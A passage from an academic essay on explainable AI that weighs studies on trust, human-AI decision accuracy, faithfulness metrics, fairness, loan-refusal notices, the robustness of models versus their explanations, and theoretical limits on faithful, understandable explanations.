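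The difference matters in practice because people who trust a system tend to check it less. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) draw on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring". If empty explanations persuade the loan officer to stop checking the model, she loses the chance to discover that her trust is misplaced. Kästner and colleagues advise developers to aim for trustworthiness first, because developers have more control over it and because trust in a system that does not work may collapse after its first serious failure.

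### Do explanations improve decisions?

If faithful explanations were enough for good decisions, people who saw them would accept the model's correct advice and reject its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations where people and the AI had a realistic chance of correcting each other. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unassisted person, at 84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions. On the reviews, participants could not earn the bonus for high accuracy by simply copying the AI.

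Each condition had around 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 percent right. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence got 89 percent, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88 percent, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks.

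Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore tended to help when the AI was right and harm when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages. With the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved performance by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to spot, which may have taught people to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

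This experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness than about explanations in general. LIME produced some of the review explanations, but one of the researchers wrote the others by selecting convincing phrases, and experts provided all the explanations for the logic questions. The human-written explanations were arguments for an answer, with no connection to how the model had reached it. They show how persuasive a good argument can be, even for a wrong answer. The LIME conditions come closer to testing whether faithfulness is sufficient, but a stronger test would compare explanations whose faithfulness the experimenters had measured.

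Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, cover a wider range of tasks but have the same limitation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Compared with people alone, g was 0.62 in experiments with explanations and 0.65 in those without. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, g was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

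Whether the person or the AI was better alone made far more difference. Working together produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying photographs of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations may be of little use to people who do not know enough about the task to find fault with them.

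Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Better performance also does not establish that the explanations were faithful. A language model's explanation may help because it contains useful facts about the problem, even if the model reached its answer in a different way.

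### Do faithfulness scores predict what people can do?

Kares and colleagues examined whether explanations of an image classifier that score well on measures such as faithfulness also help users understand the model. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one of three kinds of saliency map: LIME, Grad-CAM (which highlights broad regions) or Guided Backpropagation (which mostly highlights edges). Participants used the maps for several tasks, including estimating the classifier's accuracy, and answered questions about trust and satisfaction. The researchers also calculated mathematical scores for the maps' faithfulness, robustness, complexity and localisation (how well a map matches the object's position).

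The three kinds of evaluation gave different results. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the maps, Grad-CAM helped people most, and Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. Some scores were associated with how well people understood the classifier, but often in a counterintuitive direction. The study had slightly fewer participants than the 174 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a small to medium effect, so it could have missed modest differences in trust. Still, a developer who chose a map by its mathematical scores would have picked one that helped people less than Grad-CAM did. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already warned that high fidelity does not show whether anyone understands the system better.

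Earlier experiments with saliency maps were also discouraging. In a test with 50 people, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) found that people using the maps correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more to the model only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that the maps helped people learn about some features the system was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

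Even so, an explanation's connection to the model does seem to matter. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes an experiment by Colin and others in which some people saw maps unrelated to the AI. They predicted the AI's output worse than people who saw no maps, while real maps were more helpful. But an explanation can be exact and still uninformative, so a high faithfulness score is at best one ingredient of understanding.

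### The reply that the tasks were wrong

Poorly chosen tasks may be part of the reason explanations have failed to help people in experiments, but they cannot be the whole reason. Bansal and colleagues argue that earlier experiments gave explanations little chance to help. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were 51 percent accurate, the AI 87 percent and the two together about 75 percent. With such a gap, people may have had few opportunities to catch the AI's errors, and they would have done best by accepting every recommendation. The format of the explanations and the incentives for participants could also have discouraged careful collaboration. But when Bansal and colleagues removed the accuracy gap and paid people for beating the AI, explanations still gave no significant benefit over confidence scores alone.

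How people and AI divide the work may matter more. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, this kind of division was associated with larger gains over people working alone and with better results relative to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. At the bank, the model might decide the clear cases and leave the borderline ones to the loan officer, who would then need explanations for far fewer applicants.

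Robbins also considers whether people can check the output without an explanation. Anyone can read a beer review and see whether it is positive, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. In such cases an explanation adds little to a person's control over the decision. This fits the null result on the reviews, but we can therefore learn little from those tasks about decisions that nobody can check directly, such as a refusal of credit, where the bank never learns whether the person it turned away would have repaid.

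Robbins does not conclude that explanations are valuable there. An officer reviewing a refusal needs to judge the considerations behind it, and Robbins argues that post-hoc methods cannot be relied on to reveal them. The explanation adds a second opaque process to the first. Robbins therefore holds that explanations have some epistemic value, such as suggesting an unknown sign of skin cancer for doctors to investigate, but no ethical value. These two views are hard to reconcile. If an imperfect explanation can give a doctor a lead worth testing, it can do the same for someone investigating discrimination.

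### Fairness

Policy documents often link explainability to fairness. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 surveyed AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness, although numerous critics argue that many explanation techniques lack what people need to detect bias. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) is more optimistic and describes research on models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables when these were available. This explanation was faithful enough to guide the researchers, who could then apply and assess ways of reducing the bias.

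Whether fairness requires faithful explanations depends on the kind of fairness. The bank's regulator can compare refusal rates and error rates between districts without any explanation. But Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a model's outputs can satisfy every standard fairness criterion while its reasoning is deeply unfair, which they call procedural bias. Suppose the loan model subtracts 0.05 from everyone in one district but adds 0.05 for working at that district's largest factory. The rates might be equal across districts, yet a resident who works elsewhere loses 0.05 because of her address.

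To detect this, the regulator needs accurate information about what influences individual scores. She could get it from a faithful attribution, or by changing only the postcode on real applications and seeing how the score changes. Correlated inputs make the results of both methods harder to interpret. Faithfulness is therefore close to a requirement for evidence of procedural fairness, while for equal outcomes it is only useful. It does not guarantee either, because explaining an unfair model faithfully does not change the model.

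### Accountability

The case for requiring faithful explanations is strongest where the law requires reasons for a decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read both the regulation and the purposes of the underlying law as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. If the notice cites debt when the model relied on postcode, the applicant may spend a year paying off her debts and still have no grounds for a complaint about the postcode. Even a clear and prompt notice would not help her hold the lender to account.

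Sending notices can also become a formality. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns that explanation duties treated this way may give a misleading appearance of compliance and have no real value to the person affected. Disagreement between faithfulness measures adds to this risk, because a bank could try several and report the one that scores its preferred reasons highest.

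A regulator could prevent that by setting the measure in advance, but would have to defend the choice. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure proposed by an American bank, which compares possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons they list, calculated with a variant of SHAP. They found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's design choices and left others open. So even if the law requires faithful reasons, someone must still decide which comparisons between the notice and the model should count.

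## Does a robust explanation need a robust model, or the reverse?

Zhang and colleagues' graph for human oversight makes the robustness of a model depend on the robustness of its explanations. They describe model robustness as "ultimately grounded in" explanation robustness but give no argument for this. Calculus shows that the two kinds of robustness depend on different properties of the model.

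### Slope and curvature

Many attributions for neural networks start from the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the model's score f changes as each feature of the input x changes. Used as an explanation, the gradient ranks the feature with the steepest slope first.

Suppose the input shifts by d. The score then changes by at most

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ L‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of the shift and L is the steepest slope anywhere between the two inputs. The gradient changes by at most

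‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ b‖d‖

where b bounds the curvature, or how fast the slope itself changes. (Formally, b bounds the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.) A small L makes the model robust, and a small b makes its gradient robust. But a function can be steep without bending, and it can bend sharply without ever being steep.

A linear model that adds up 100 features, each with a weight of 1, is an example of a steep function that never bends. Its gradient is 1 for every feature at every input, so the explanation never changes. But tiny changes to the features can still reverse the decision. If every feature is 0.05, the score is 5, and lowering each feature by 0.06 brings the score down to −1.

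For the opposite case, take a wavy model with two features:

f = 0.0001 sin(100 x₁) + 0.005 x₂

The slope for x₁ is 0.01 cos(100 x₁), and the slope for x₂ is always 0.005. At x₁ = 0, x₁ therefore ranks first, with twice the influence of x₂. Moving x₁ to 0.0157 changes the score by only 0.0001, but the slope for x₁ falls almost to zero, so the feature that ranked first now has almost no influence. The model is never steeper than about 0.011, so its score is very stable, but its curvature reaches 1.

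Neither kind of robustness implies the other. The link in the graph doesn't hold even if it is read more loosely, as a prerequisite, because a developer could build the wavy model and make its score stable without ever having a stable explanation. The two might still tend to occur together in the networks people train, but experiments would have to test that.

### Fragile explanations and clearer gradients

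Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that would change its explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They succeeded on 512 correctly classified photographs. Even when they randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

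Ghorbani and colleagues traced the problem to curvature. When a disturbance d is added to the input, the gradient changes by approximately the Hessian times d, which is zero for a linear model. In a network with one layer, the disturbance that changes the explanation most also changes the score most. In deeper networks, the disturbances that most change the explanation and the score can be at right angles, so a disturbance can alter the explanation drastically while barely changing the score.

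In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely perceptible changes to a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched one they had chosen in advance, that of a photograph of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

Their theorem limits how much the gradient's direction can change between the original and altered images. The two images have nearly the same score, so both lie on the surface of all inputs with that score, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Its direction can turn by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance between the images along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can get very different explanations.

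Dombrowski and colleagues also found a way to make explanations more robust without changing the robustness of the model. Many networks use functions with a kink, where the slope jumps. The researchers replaced the kinks with smooth curves in a copy of the network and computed explanations from that copy, while the original network still made the predictions. These explanations were much harder to change, but they described the original network only approximately.

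Other researchers started from robust models. The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which developers train it on inputs altered to increase its error as much as possible. Tsipras and others reported in 2019 that the gradients of such models look more meaningful to people. That same year, Etmann and others linked robustness to interpretable gradients, using small images such as handwritten digits.

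Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offered an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. They proved that, for very small disturbances, a model's gradient points along this part exactly to the extent that disturbances leading away from it leave the model's output unchanged. They also proved that the best possible classifier has gradients confined to the features that distinguish the classes, such as the bird and not the sky behind it, and argued that robust models approximate this behaviour. But they distinguished weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and the look of the gradients differently, so more robustness is not always better.

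*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) adds a simpler mechanism. When each feature can move only a limited distance, adversarial training acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. In the linear model, if each of the 100 features can move by 0.06, the score can fall by 6, which is 0.06 times that sum. Adversarial training pushes the sum down, which can bring many slopes close to zero. The resulting map highlights few pixels and looks clean.

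This penalty acts on slope, not curvature, so it can explain why robust models have clearer gradients but gives no reason to expect those gradients to be stable. A clear gradient is also not necessarily more faithful than a noisy one, since both can be exact.

### Newer tests

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested stability directly. They trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a filter that smooths the network's intermediate results. These are their results for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs:

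| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity of the maps (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

Adding random noise to the images changed the maps of adversarially trained models less than those of ordinary models, so in this test the two kinds of robustness improved together. However, relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output, got worse. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so this ratio can worsen even when the explanation has become steadier. Still, the result shows that a steady output does not guarantee an equally steady explanation.

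Bhusal and colleagues say that smoothing restores stability, but this overstates their results. On all three of their image sets, smoothing improved relative output stability compared with adversarial training alone but did not quite reach the level of ordinary training. In a study with 65 graduate students, the smoothed models' maps got the highest ratings for trust, at 3.14 out of 5, against 3.08 for adversarial training alone and 2.02 for ordinary training. Those ratings measure how much trust participants felt, and the participants did not have to use the maps to find errors.

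Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that the two kinds of robustness are separate. They attacked explanations by altering an image to make its explanation map resemble another image's, and measured explanation robustness as the distance remaining between the two maps. On CIFAR-10, they used a form of adversarial training with adjustable strength to raise accuracy under attack from 0 to 35 percent. The remaining distance rose from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), which looks like a large gain in explanation robustness.

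But the more robust model's maps were further apart before the attack, at 18.6 compared with 10.4 for the fragile model. The attack reduced that distance by 38 percent in the robust model and 40 percent in the fragile one. By this measure, making the model much more robust barely made its explanations more robust.

Chen and colleagues then added a training term that either rewarded or penalised changes in the explanation. On a larger network, accuracy under attack was about 29 percent with either setting, but the attack removed 33 percent of the distance with one and 48 percent with the other. This supports their conclusion, although the model whose explanations changed more easily had also lost much of its ordinary accuracy. Some of their other results are less reliable. In one test on pictures of clothing, accuracy was higher under attack than on undisturbed images, so the attack probably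 failed to find the worst disturbances.

Some evidence also supports the link that Zhang and colleagues propose. Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and others in which training a model to have more human-like gradients made the model more robust. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained to resist changes to their explanations also resisted attacks on their predictions. Better explanations may therefore be one way to make a model robust, but they are not necessary, because ordinary adversarial training increases model robustness without reference to explanations.

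### Explanations as a check on robustness

Zhang and colleagues' claim is more plausible if it means that people need stable explanations to find out whether a model is robust. Their audit graph works this way, but such explanations are not always necessary, since researchers measured the accuracy under attack reported above without any explanations.

Stable explanations can nevertheless make the check easier. If b bounds the curvature, then

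|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖‖d‖ + (b/2)‖d‖²

An auditor who knows b can use the gradient at one input to calculate how far any shift of a given length could move the score, whereas testing individual shifts may miss the worst one. For the linear model, b is 0, so the explanation is perfectly stable and the auditor can use it to calculate exactly when the decision flips. The score reaches zero once every feature has dropped by 0.05, so the model is fragile.

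The same formula is of little use for the wavy model. For a shift of length 0.6, it gives an upper limit of 0.19 on the change in score, but the true maximum is about 0.003. The model is robust, but the check is inconclusive because the gradient is unstable. An auditor could establish robustness another way, such as by bounding the slope.

So the claim holds only in a weak form, that stable explanations are one useful source of evidence about robustness. The auditor also needs more than a single gradient to learn b, because one gradient does not show how quickly the gradient changes nearby.

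### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine how much anyone can conclude from an explanation without such background knowledge. They start with a set F of all the functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Suppose the user is the loan officer, and the model has given the refused applicant, x₀, a score of 0.52. Two smaller sets follow:

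- F_predict contains every function in F that also gives her 0.52.
- F_explain contains every function in F that gives her 0.52 and has the same explanation at x₀.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which means the explanation has ruled something out. An explanation that only repeats the score is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful.

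Their main definition is stricter and requires the explanation to rule out some pattern of predictions for other people. Each function in F_predict gives a list of scores to a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample for which F_predict allows some list that F_explain does not.

A decision tree shows the difference between the two definitions. Its score changes only where the tree splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient is a non-trivial explanation because it rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's values. But it doesn't rule out any scores for the other applicants, so the officer has learned nothing useful about the model.

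Günther and colleagues prove the following results for common explanation methods. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant, such as "debts above €8,000 and less than a year in the job", together with the rule's precision. Precision is the share of cases the rule covers that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if all the user knows is that the model is | Informative if the user knows that |
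|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its slope | both the slope and how fast it changes have known limits |
| SHAP (the common interventional version) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | the model is a decision tree of any depth |
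| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope has one and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | | the model is a tree or a continuous function |

The proof for gradients uses the same trick as the wavy model. One can bend any function in a tiny region around x₀ to give it almost any gradient there, without changing its predictions for the other sampled applicants. The wavy model stays within 0.0001 of the linear function 0.005 x₂, which does not depend on x₁, yet the wavy model's gradient at x₁ = 0 ranks x₁ first. That gradient is exact, but a user who does not know how smooth the model is cannot conclude anything from it about other inputs.

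Knowing that the model is smooth changes this. Suppose the refused applicant's score falls by 0.02 for each extra €1,000 of debt, measured at her present debt of €9,000, and the bank guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.01 for every €1,000. Paying off €3,000 would then raise her score by 0.06, give or take 0.045, to somewhere between 0.535 and 0.625. The range includes the threshold of 0.60, so the payment might not get her the loan, but it is certain not to lower her score.

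A limit on the model's slope is a form of model robustness, and it can be enough to support a conclusion from a counterfactual. If the applicant would score 0.61 with debts of €6,000, and each extra €1,000 of debt can lower her score by at most 0.05, then she would also get the loan with debts of €6,200. To draw a conclusion from a gradient, the user also needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is explanation robustness. In both cases, someone has to know something about the model before the explanation can support a conclusion, which is nearly the reverse of grounding the model's robustness in its explanations.

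Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals apply to any finite number of explanations, not just one, because the model's function could bend in a tiny region around each explained input. The same holds for imperfect anchors that do not overlap.

The standard is strict because it counts only conclusions that the user can draw with certainty. A developer who considers such needle-like bends unlikely may reasonably learn from a gradient. Günther and colleagues accept this for debugging and exploratory work, and suggest developing a version based on high probability in future research. The standard is also lenient in that an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model even in a tiny region, which may not help the applicant. The theory covers only data in tables, so it does not directly settle what people can learn from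 maps of images. Still, the bank can apply it by stating a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation.

### When robustness costs faithfulness

Explanation robustness is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a set distance. A method that always returns the same picture, whatever the input or the model, is perfectly robust by this measure but useless, because the picture reveals nothing about the model.

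A milder conflict arises when the model's own output changes abruptly with a small change in input. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.08 to the score once an applicant has been in her job for twelve months. Explanations for applicants with eleven and twelve months should differ, even if both are refused, because the model treats them differently. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their fragile maps. Each map correctly showed the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the fragility came from the network. A method that produced the same map for both images would have hidden that fragility. Tan and Tian also argued in 2023 that making explanations more robust can make them less faithful.

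The size of the conflict can be calculated. If the true gradient changes by Δ between two inputs and the explanation can change by at most δ, the explanation must be wrong by at least (Δ − δ)/2 at one of them. In the wavy model, the true slope for x₁ is 0.01 at one input and nearly 0 at the other. An explanation that stays the same must be off by at least 0.005 at one of the two inputs, which is as much as the whole influence of x₂. If the model's curvature is low, Δ is small and there is no conflict.

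This calculation measures faithfulness as agreement with the exact gradient. Under a different test, smoothing can improve both robustness and faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues use infidelity, which compares the change in the model's output that an attribution predicts with the actual change, and they apply it to sizeable changes in the input. In most of their experiments, moderate smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity.

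The wavy model shows how this is possible. Averaging its gradient over a full wave gives 0 for x₁ and 0.005 for x₂ everywhere. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the exact gradient predicts that the score will rise by 0.01, and the average predicts no change. The score actually changes by about 0.00005, so the average is far more accurate. If x₁ changes by only 0.001, the exact gradient is almost perfectly right, while the average still predicts no change. Someone checking what happens if a clerk mistypes the last digit of an income may therefore need the exact gradient, while the average is more useful to an applicant planning to pay off thousands of euros.

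Making an explanation more robust therefore makes it less faithful when the explanation has to vary less than the model does over the changes that matter to the user. Smoothing it less than that removes detail that would have misled the user. Retraining the model to be smoother avoids the conflict but may reduce accuracy. In Bhusal and colleagues' work, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 percent.

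### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply a different sense of robustness, taken from the philosophy of science, to explanations. In this sense, a result is robust if several independent methods lead to it, since methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. If LIME, SHAP and a saliency map all identify the same features as important, the finding is probably not an artefact of any one method.

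They add two safeguards. First, the methods must not agree indiscriminately, so they should give different explanations for clearly different cases or models. Second, each method must be robust on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. The method that always returns the same picture fails this second requirement, as do the saliency maps that failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights.

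The gradient method would fail Schuster and Boge's demand for similar explanations in similar cases when applied to the wavy model described earlier, although it reports that model correctly. The model gives nearly the same score to two nearly identical inputs, but its exact gradients at those inputs differ greatly. Schuster and Boge allow users to set the tolerances according to context, but to set them sensibly, someone would first have to know how much the model's gradients vary between similar inputs.

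Methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For the wavy model, the exact gradient ranks x₁ first, which is correct for very small changes, while the averaged gradient ranks x₂ first, which is correct for larger ones. Schuster and Boge restrict comparisons to methods with the same explanatory goal, which would rule out comparing an explanation of one decision with an explanation of the whole model. The restriction would need to be tighter to rule out comparing these two gradients, because both explain a single output.

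Agreement between methods does not prove them correct either, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. The earlier applicant's score includes 0.16 for having a high income or no debts. A gradient gives both features no influence, because a small change to either does not change the score. Removing one feature at a time gives the same result. The two methods agree that only his time in the job matters, and both miss the larger part of what raised his score because neither changes income and debts together.

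Checking whether explanation methods agree is therefore more useful for exposing problems than for certifying explanations. Schuster and Boge note that LIME and SHAP have rarely agreed in some studies. When they disagree, a loan officer has good reason to investigate before sending either explanation to an applicant. Schuster and Boge's study is purely conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to determine how often explanations that pass all their criteria are correct.

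## Can an explanation be accessible and still faithful?

An accurate explanation does not help the refused applicant if the bank never sends it to her, if she cannot understand it, or if she is blind and it arrives as a picture of a bar chart. Researchers use "accessible" to describe an explanation that avoids any one of these problems. The problems have different causes, and making an explanation understandable conflicts most directly with keeping it faithful.

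### Obtaining, using and understanding an explanation

The institution mostly determines whether people can obtain an explanation, and the format largely determines whether disabled people can use it. Whether people understand it depends on its content, its wording, and what they already know.

Researchers have given little attention to disabled users. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations on end users. SHAP appeared in 33 and LIME in 30, and both often present their results as charts. Three of the 79 papers discussed accessibility, mainly colour schemes for colour-blind readers. Only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026), a survey of explanations for assistive technology, cites work by Hong and Kacorri on how blind people handle errors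 made by such tools. That work found existing explanation techniques unsuitable for them. For example, a blind person who uses an app to identify tins cannot check its answer by looking at a heatmap of the photograph.

Peixoto and colleagues also built a prototype for an imagined user, a 45-year-old traffic manager with sight loss, and discussed it with experts and people with sight loss. Their preliminary finding was that non-visual users understood simplified explanations better than detailed ones. One imagined user and one design session are weak evidence, but a plausible reason for the result is that a sighted loan officer can glance at a chart of 40 features and pick out the longest bar, while someone using a screen reader has to listen to 40 numbers one after another.

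The bank can solve part of this problem without losing accuracy if it sorts the numbers by size, so that a listener hears the most important ones first and can stop at any point. Heatmaps are harder to put into words, because a sentence such as "the model relied on the left lung" has to summarize thousands of pixel values, and whoever writes it may get it wrong.

### Which kind of access comes first?

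Zhang and colleagues treat accessibility as a prerequisite in both of their graphs and list understandability as a separate goal. This makes sense if accessibility means people can obtain the explanation, because the applicant cannot contest reasons she never received. A usable format is also a prerequisite, since a letter that contains only an unlabelled image is little better than no letter for a blind applicant.

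Whether readers understand an explanation depends on its format, wording and length, and on what they already know. The bank can put its reasons in every letter, but that doesn't guarantee applicants will understand them, so it has to test whether they do.

Faithfulness and these kinds of access do not depend on each other. An accurate report can sit in a locked cabinet, and a prompt, plainly worded letter with an audio version can give the wrong reasons. To contest the refusal effectively, she needs an explanation that is both accessible and faithful.

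### Why short explanations leave things out

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, note that simplifying an explanation sometimes reduces its fidelity. The bank's two-condition surrogate rule, for example, gives the wrong decision for 8 applicants in 100. The bank could add conditions to cover those 8, but the rule might then become as complicated as the model.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a general version of this conflict:

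E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e_X| + 2 log(L|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

E stands for the average over the inputs X and correct outputs Y that occur in the task. The other terms are:

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. The quantity −log Q(y|x), called log-perplexity, is small when the model gives the correct output a high probability.
- e_x is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on input x. This means a text from which a fixed computer program can calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. |e_x| is its length in characters, and L is the largest number of digits needed to store one character.
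- C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the input, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the model or the task.

Ignoring small terms, the model's expected log-perplexity plus the length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the expected complexity of the task.

The proof reconstructs the correct output, y, by using the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities and then adding a code that picks out y from the possible outputs. An efficient code is shorter for likelier outputs and needs about −log Q(y|x) digits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the digits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

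Suppose the correct answer to a typical question has a complexity of 10,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, a weak model with a log-perplexity of 9,500 bits could have a completely faithful explanation of 500 bits, or about 70 characters at 7 bits each. For a strong model with a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, such an explanation needs at least 9,000 bits, or about 1,300 characters.

That is still less than a page, but it covers only one answer. The inequality also applies to a million questions treated as one long question. If the answers share no pattern, a completely faithful explanation of the strong model's behaviour on all of them needs about 9 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year.

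An explanation cannot be both completely faithful and interpretable by people if the task is complex and the model performs well. A completely faithful explanation of such a model must be long, and nobody can interpret a text too long to read. The model's own parameters are completely faithful in this sense, but even a small language model with a billion parameters takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format.

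A long text can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, such as "01" written a million times. Such a text also has a short equivalent, here the instruction to write "01" a million times. So if no short explanation exists, no long but repetitive one does either.

### How far the theorem reaches

A task can be complex in this sense without creating a conflict between accessibility and faithfulness. A typical record of 1,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best model gives heads and tails equal probability, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and one sentence explains the model completely. The conflict arises when a model can predict the outputs but no short rule can.

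Suzuki and Wang suspect that writing text is such a task, because no program did it well before large language models. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task like this.

The theorem implies almost nothing for a single loan decision. The statement "her score is 0.52" gives the model's exact output for the applicant, so it counts as a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on her application. Günther and colleagues call this kind of explanation trivial. The theorem is more demanding if the explanation must also reproduce the model's internal calculations. Suzuki and Wang allow for this by treating those calculations as part of the output.

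A bank might also use a model simple enough to print in full, such as a table that awards points for income and job tenure. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That assumption is sensible for large language models but too broad for AI in general.

The theorem also covers only complete faithfulness, and most people who use an explanation need much less. Suzuki and Wang themselves advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. The statement that the applicant would have scored 0.61 with debts of €6,000 is short and exactly true. It doesn't cover other applicants or other changes, but it may be all she needs to plan her next application.

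The difficulty is deciding which parts matter. If the bank decides, it can accurately report the effect of debt but leave out the effect of postcode. A short explanation can therefore contain only true statements and still mislead the applicant about why the bank refused her.

### How much detail helps people?

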